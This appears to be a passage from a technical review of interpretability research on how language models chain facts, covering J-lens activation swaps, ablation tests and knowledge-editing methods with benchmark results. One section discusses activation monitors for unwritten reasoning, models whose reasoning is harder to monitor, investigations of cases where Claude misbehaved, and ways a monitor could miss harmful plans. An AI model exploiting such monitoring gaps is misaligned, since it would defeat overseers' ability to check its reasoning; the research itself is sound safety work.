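Later steps in this calculation clearly used later layers. Csordás and colleagues found no such pattern in Llama when they compared questions with different numbers of hops. The result here comes from one arithmetic template in which the prompt supplies every number, so it can't show whether chains of stored facts behave the same way.

Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 on the same calculation bear directly on cross-layer binding, because they test whether each result reaches the right next operation.

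| Swap | New top answer | Calculation it matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 to 63 | 70 | 63 + 7 |
| 21 to 63 | 133 | 63 × 2 + 7 |
| "doubled" to "tripled" | 70 | 21 × 3 + 7 |

The number 63 led to different answers depending on which result it replaced. When it replaced 21, the model still doubled it and added 7. When it replaced 42, the model only added 7. Later layers therefore calculate with these numbers, which don't just push the model towards a fixed output.

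The third swap changed the operation instead of the number. Sonnet seems to have combined "times" and "2" into a single concept, doubling, before applying it to 21. The model could apply each operation to the right number if the layers that double run before the layers that add 7, with each operation acting on whatever number is present at that stage. Gurnee and colleagues do not test that explanation.

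Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer, so the first addition apparently used representations that the J-lens misses. Swapping 7 made the expected new answer much more likely, but 49 remained the most likely.

### One country, several questions

The tests on the Dallas prompt did not show whether the California features represent a state that any question can use or only promote the answer "Sacramento". Gurnee and colleagues tested a similar question by making the same swap in prompts that asked about different facts. When they replaced France with China, the model's answers changed to Beijing for the capital, Chinese for the language and Asia for the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the answer for the currency changed to the yuan. A China vector that only promoted "Beijing" could not produce all of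 these answers.

The full test had four categories, with four entities and four questions in each. Every entity replaced every other entity in its category, giving 12 swaps per question and 192 in total. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of these swaps (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength.

Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, the swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases for countries, none of 48 for number words, and 34 of 96 for the remaining two categories, months and animals, combined. These results support the Hugging Face article's conclusion that the model can reuse a representation for different questions, but that the representation doesn't control the answer perfectly.

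Failures were most common when the original activation contained little of the original entity's J-lens vector. That could mean the model doesn't represent small numbers this way, or that it does but the J-lens vectors for number words point in the wrong direction. One clue may be that, in the calculation with 21 and 42, swaps worked well for numbers the model had computed but not for 4 and 17, which it had read in the prompt.

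These prompts name the country, so they involve only one hop. In the two-hop tests, however, the same kind of J-lens vector also worked for countries that the model had to infer. At least part of the representation of China therefore has the same effect whether the prompt names China or the model recalls it. That would help solve the format mismatch between layers in small models, although the two complete representations could still differ in many other ways.

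### Which parts of the network read and write it

If many operations use the same representation, the network's weights should be unusually well connected to it. Gurnee and colleagues passed J-lens vectors through the next layer's MLP block and measured the length of the output. In the middle layers, the output was up to about ten times as long as for random directions. The vectors that individual neurons write showed no such increase.

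Some attention heads also copy J-lens vectors between positions particularly well. When the researchers switched off the best 1% of these heads in the relevant layers, 67% of the J-lens's top 25 words remained in the worst-affected middle layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads from the same layers. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

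These results don't yet establish a circuit for two-hop questions, because the researchers tested the heads on other tasks and don't identify the components that recall a particular bridge or use it for the second hop. J-lens vectors are also more strongly connected to the weights that determine what attention copies than to those that determine which positions it copies from, so the method reveals less about how a model selects the right entity for each relation.

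Work on a different model gives some support to the idea of a shared format. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the J-lens to interpret the outputs of individual neurons. When they moved some of these outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. But they judge meaning by the effect on the text the model produces. A neuron's output could therefore promote "Texas" in every layer without being in a form that every layer can use to look up the state's capital.

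### What fails without these representations

The swaps change one concept at a time. To find out how much the model depends on verbalizable representations in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed many at once from Sonnet 4.5. At each position, they deleted the activation's components along the ten strongest J-lens vectors. They excluded vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they would not simply prevent the model from saying its answer. They repeated the test with three ranges of layers, which they call light, medium and heavy ablation.

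Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Its effects on other tasks varied.

| Scores almost unchanged | Scores well below those of an intact Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | two-hop questions |
| SQuAD, which asks for answers stated in a passage | TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions |
| judging sentiment | translation and summaries |
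| judging whether a sentence is grammatical | analogies and simple ciphers |
| picking the odd one out | writing sonnets |

Scores on TriviaQA fell sharply, which fits poorly with a simple distinction between recalling one fact and chaining two. The paper mentions one-step factual recall as an example of automatic processing, and Anthropic's summary also lists simple facts among the things that don't need these representations.

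One possible reason is that some trivia questions describe a person or place indirectly and so have a hidden extra hop. Another is that TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer itself, while the unaffected tasks mostly let it choose from options, assign a label or copy from a passage. If the second explanation is right, part of the collapse on two-hop questions may come from trouble producing a recalled answer, not only from losing the bridge.

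On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ablation did much less damage to the model's performance when it wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. This is consistent with written steps replacing some of the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

Another experiment shows that a model can represent a concept without using it for the task at hand. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped its internal representation of the language's name, for example from Spanish to French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens showed the language's name about equally often in both tasks.

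### Bridges that the lens can miss

The ordinary J-lens has vectors only for single tokens. When the bridge was "photosynthesis", its closest match was the fragment "phot". Many names of people and places also span more than one token, which limits the two-hop questions that researchers can study with the lens.

Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with what they call a template lens. They had Claude write passages that lead naturally to a chosen word, then averaged the model's activations just before the word would appear. After correcting for how activations vary in general, they had a vector for the whole word. On a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, using these vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the first fragments of their names did not. But the template lens sometimes shows the final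 answer too early, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

The J-lens also gives a list of words without showing how they fit together. "William", "wife" and "father" could all be near the top, whether the question is about William's wife's father or his father's wife. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may organise these concepts in ways that a list can't capture. They also don't know how a concept enters the verbalizable part.

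In roughly the first third of the network, the J-lens shows very little that makes sense. The model may not have formed such concepts yet, or the lens may be unable to read them there. Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes and found bridge entities in about the first third of the layers in six other models, so the J-lens could miss bridges that form this early.

Some of the noise comes from how the researchers calculate the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad ones. It also changes how derivatives flow backwards through the model and filters out irrelevant words. In their tests it found intermediate results more reliably than the original J-lens, though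 they describe the work as preliminary. By late November 2026 there were so many versions that mischief (2026) wrote a guide to them, *the logit lens zoo*. The guide points readers to WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for comparing them.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

The J-lens can show that a model has identified Texas without explaining how the weights produced that result. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was putting less emphasis on explaining how weights produce results. Lindsey (2026), who supervised the work on the J-lens, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

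Tools that translate a model's activity into text can help with this even without a full account of the model's mechanisms. The J-lens produces a list of words. The natural-language autoencoder trains one network to describe an activation in sentences and a second to rebuild the activation from the description. The sentences can express relationships between concepts, but this method takes more compute to run, and its descriptions may include false details.

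Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the autoencoder by giving them to an AI agent that had to assess 18 claims about Opus 4.6's internal reasoning in six transcripts. The agent did about as well with the J-lens as with the autoencoder on four transcripts and worse on the other two. The test favoured the autoencoder because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used it.

The change came partly because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also investigates cases where Claude misbehaved, and the main question is often what the model was thinking when it acted.

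Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues describe moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to working on problems whose solutions would directly help make AI safe, with measurable results along the way.

Lindsey argues that as models do more unwritten reasoning, it becomes more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect their activations directly. Gurnee and colleagues expect the J-lens to be useful for such monitoring, but they don't claim it is sufficient. It might miss a harmful behaviour that has become automatic, or a plan whose main concept has no single-token name.

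## Editing one fact and testing the answers that depend on it

If someone edits a model so that it names Houston as the capital of Texas, it should also name Houston as the capital of the state containing Dallas. This should happen automatically if the second hop uses the same stored fact as the direct question, so editing tests how models combine facts. In practice, many edits have changed the direct answer but not the answers that depend on it. Possible reasons include a second copy of the fact stored at another depth, a shortcut that bypasses the fact, and a superficial edit.

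### What an edit should change

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark that much of this research uses. One of its questions asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The chain runs from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton, to Pixar, to Emeryville.

| New fact | Correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| None | Emeryville |
| James Watt created WALL-E | Glasgow |
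| Stanton works for the University of Glasgow | Glasgow |
| Pixar's headquarters are in Beijing | Beijing |
| The University of Glasgow's headquarters are in Beijing | Emeryville |
| James Watt created WALL-E, and the University of Glasgow's headquarters are in Beijing | Beijing |

The benchmark uses the pair of edits in the last row. An edit should also leave some answers unchanged, as in the second-to-last row, where the original chain never reaches Glasgow.

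### Edits that changed only the direct answer

Zhong and colleagues edited GPT-J with several methods, including ROME and MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts and several layers. They then asked 3,000 questions with two to four hops.

| | Before editing | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited facts recalled | | 88.3% | 96.2% |
| Chains with every single fact recalled | 100% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
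| Multi-hop questions, immediate answer | 40.5% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Multi-hop questions, chain of thought | 39.5% | 19.9% | 11.8% |

These scores are generous because a model had to answer only one of three wordings of each question correctly. On a separate set of real-world changes, such as a new British prime minister, GPT-J recalled every fact edited with ROME but answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

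The chain-of-thought results suggest that depth is only part of the problem. Writing out each step should largely avoid problems of depth, yet after editing with ROME, the model answered only about half as many questions correctly as before. Some edits probably worked for one wording of a fact but not for another.

### A second copy in deeper layers

Accuracy on two-hop questions depends heavily on which hop was edited. In *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-J with PMET, a method related to MEMIT. The model answered 64% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but only 3% when it was the second.

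In a larger test with chains of up to four hops, the model gave the old answer about as often after editing as before when the edited facts came late in the chain (42% versus 44%), so the edit had hardly changed whatever produces those answers.

The IFMET paper argues that early MLPs look up a fact when the prompt names its subject, while later MLPs look it up when the model has to infer the subject. IFMET therefore makes a second edit in deeper layers, using a two-hop prompt such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is".

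| Edit | Multi-hop questions | Direct question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early layers only (PMET) | 15.9% | 88.2% |
| Early and deep layers (IFMET) | 28.4% | 99.6% |
| Deep layers only | 23.1% | 66.6% |
| IFMET with a direct prompt for the deep edit | 17.7% | 100% |
| IFMET with the second edit moved to early layers | 15.1% | 99.6% |

The early edit mostly changes the direct answer, while the deep edit helps more with chains. This pattern would be well explained if the model stored two copies of each fact. But as with single facts, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited layer stores the fact, so the deep edit may only have added another way to reach the new answer.

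He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, varied the depth of a single ROME edit in GPT-J. The last column gives accuracy on a reworded direct question about the second-hop fact.

| Edited layer | Two-hop, first fact edited | Two-hop, second fact edited | Direct question, second fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 79.7% |
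| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 72.1% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 28.1% |

Early edits work better for the first hop and late edits for the second, although late edits are less robust to rewording. Dividing the third column by the fourth gives about 5% at layer 5 and 36% at layer 20, so late edits have a larger advantage for the second hop than in the raw scores.

Writing the same fact into six layers raised the second-hop score to 39.8%, but the edit seems to have made the model repeat the new entity too readily. This inflates the score because the new entity is the correct answer when the edited fact comes last. A score for leaving related facts unchanged fell from 76 to 17, and accuracy on questions where the first hop was edited was lower than when only layer 5 was edited.

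Evidence that doesn't depend on editing also points to two copies of each fact. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, measured how many two-hop answers transformers of different sizes can learn. Their results are consistent with models learning each fact twice when they answer immediately, but only once when they use a chain of thought. But their probes found no sign of the second copy. Storing facts at the right depth is also not always enough. Balesni and colleagues trained invented facts into layers in the right order, and the model still could not chain them.

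### One-hop and two-hop circuits compared

If a second hop uses different parts of the network from a direct question, researchers should be able to find them before editing anything. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, looked for them in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They treated the model as a graph of attention and MLP components and scored each connection:

score = (x_clean − x_corrupt) × average gradient

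Here x_clean is the activation passing along the connection for a prompt about, say, Fernando Santos's country, and x_corrupt is the activation for the same prompt with Lionel Messi instead. The gradient measures how much a small change in the activation affects the output. Averaging it over several points between the two prompts helps because the gradient at a single point can be near zero even for an important component.

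Researchers compared a two-hop question, which leads from the video game *Crysis 2* to its developer Crytek and then to English, with a direct question that leads from Crytek to English. If an edit changes the game's developer, the two-hop answer should become the language that the same relation gives for the new developer. If an edit changes the language linked to Crytek, both answers should change. The two-hop circuit contained components that the direct question's circuit lacked, mostly in the middle and late layers, and an edit guided only by the direct question could miss them.

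This comparison covers only one chain, and the extra components don't necessarily hold a second copy of the Crytek fact. Some may only perform the first hop, from *Crysis 2* to Crytek, which the two-hop prompt also requires. Subtracting the circuit for that hop too would help show which components are specific to chaining.

To test the functions of individual attention heads, Zhao and colleagues restored one head's clean output at a time on 100 chains and measured how far this brought back the bridge or the final answer. Of the 54 heads with a noticeable effect, 14 mainly affected the bridge, 9 mainly affected the answer and 31 affected both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge group and 31 for the answer group. But they measured effects on the bridge with a direct question about the first hop, so the test doesn't show that the same heads supply the bridge in a two-hop question.

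Their editing method, MCircKE, keeps the highest-scoring connections and trains only the components they link. It uses LoRA, which adds a small trainable update to each chosen weight matrix. The table compares its multi-hop accuracy with that of ROME, LoRA on the whole model, and CaKE, a 2025 method that trains the model on exercises that use the new fact.

| Model | ROME | LoRA | CaKE | MCircKE |
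| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 15.0% | 24.1% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 12.5% | 25.6% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | 23.2% | 9.8% | 56.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 31.2% | 35.4% | 46.2% |

The choice of components to edit matters. In a test on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, editing the circuit gave 67.7% multi-hop accuracy, compared with 39.3% for the whole network, 26.0% for all the MLPs and 15.1% for an equally large random set of connections. The weak MLP result suggests that attention has to change too. However, MCircKE finds its circuit with a multi-hop prompt that joins the original facts, so unlike ROME, it uses information about how the model will use the new fact.

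Comparisons between editors also depend heavily on the setup. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) reported 63% for CaKE and 9% for ROME on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, using the same version of the benchmark. But in Zhao and colleagues' test, ROME scored slightly higher than CaKE.

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduces another editor that targets two sets of layers. The paper proposes that "query" neurons carry the bridge and activate "value" neurons, which hold information about the answer. Editing both kinds of layer in Qwen3-8B gave 58% multi-hop accuracy, compared with 21% for PMET. Leaving out the two most important value layers reduced this to 35%. But the tests used chain-of-thought prompts, so the gain may not come from a second hop inside the network. The paper also places GPT-J's value layers at 28 to 30, although GPT-J has only 28 layers.

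### Shortcuts that bypass the edited fact

A memorised shortcut from Dallas to Austin would survive an edit to the capital of Texas. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) identified neurons important for three questions about the same multi-hop fact and set them to zero. This reduced failures due to shortcuts, and more multi-hop edits succeeded. The result supports the idea that shortcuts cause some failures, although switching off neurons may also remove other information that favours the old answer.

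Shortcuts don't easily explain why the edited fact's position matters so much. A direct link from Dallas to Austin bypasses Texas, so changing Dallas's state should be as unlikely to update the answer as changing Texas's capital. But with PMET, edits like the change to Dallas's state usually worked, while edits like the change to Texas's capital almost never did.

### When the model can state a fact but not use it

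Fine-tuning fails in the opposite direction. Shi applied LoRA to every layer of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared this with AlphaEdit, which changes early MLPs.

| Method | Edited fact first | Edited fact second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 81–89% |
| AlphaEdit | 46–53% | 2–12% |

The high scores for fine-tuning are probably inflated, again because the new entity is the answer. The fine-tuned models kept only 26% to 42% of their correct answers about other subjects of the same relation. The low score is more informative because it shows that a model could correctly state that a person is now a citizen of Japan and still fail to name the head of state of that person's country. In 25% to 56% of such errors, models trained by fine-tuning or CaKE answered with the bridge, which is "Japan" in this example.

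CaKE was meant to prevent this. In one of its exercises, Japan is on page 6 of a book, and the model must answer which page shows the person's country. Yao and colleagues found large gains on MQuAKE as a whole. But in Shi's tests, CaKE scored 27% to 34% on questions where the edited fact comes first and an unedited one follows, about the same as plain fine-tuning. It outperformed fine-tuning on questions whose answer is the new entity.

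Shi's patching experiments show that the second hop was mostly intact in the edited models but was receiving the wrong bridge. In Qwen2.5-7B edited with the earlier methods, patching in a clean copy of the new bridge raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%. Conversely, putting the old country back into models that could use the new fact reduced accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31% across the three models.

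Shi's method, LEGIBLE, corrects the bridge during training by adding two terms to the usual loss:

loss = L_text + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_read = ‖h − e‖² ÷ ‖e‖²

Here h is the edited model's state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is the original model's state when it processes "Japan" in a neutral sentence. L_keep penalizes changes to the states for other people, and w sets the relative weight of the two terms.

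With this method, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 71% of the questions with an edited first fact, compared with 54% for the unedited model on the original chains. When Shi instead pulled h towards the direction that makes the model output "Japan", accuracy was 22% to 23% across the three models. So accuracy depends on whether the new bridge has a form that later layers can use, not only on whether it produces the right word.

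The method also helped with questions about the invented people that Balesni and colleagues had used to rule out memorised answers. Llama 3 8B's two-hop accuracy was 17% with fine-tuning and 49% with the method, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. Shortcuts can't explain the original failures, because the model had no old facts about these people.

An edited second fact needs a different test. Researchers could teach a model that an invented person lives in Texas, edit the capital of Texas to Houston, and ask for the capital of that person's state. If the model still answers Austin, it can't be using a memorised link from the person to Austin, so it is much more likely to be using an unedited copy of the capital fact. Researchers could then insert the model's internal representation of Texas before the edited layer. If the answer changes to Houston, the model could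 use the edited fact but had been identifying Texas too late to do so.
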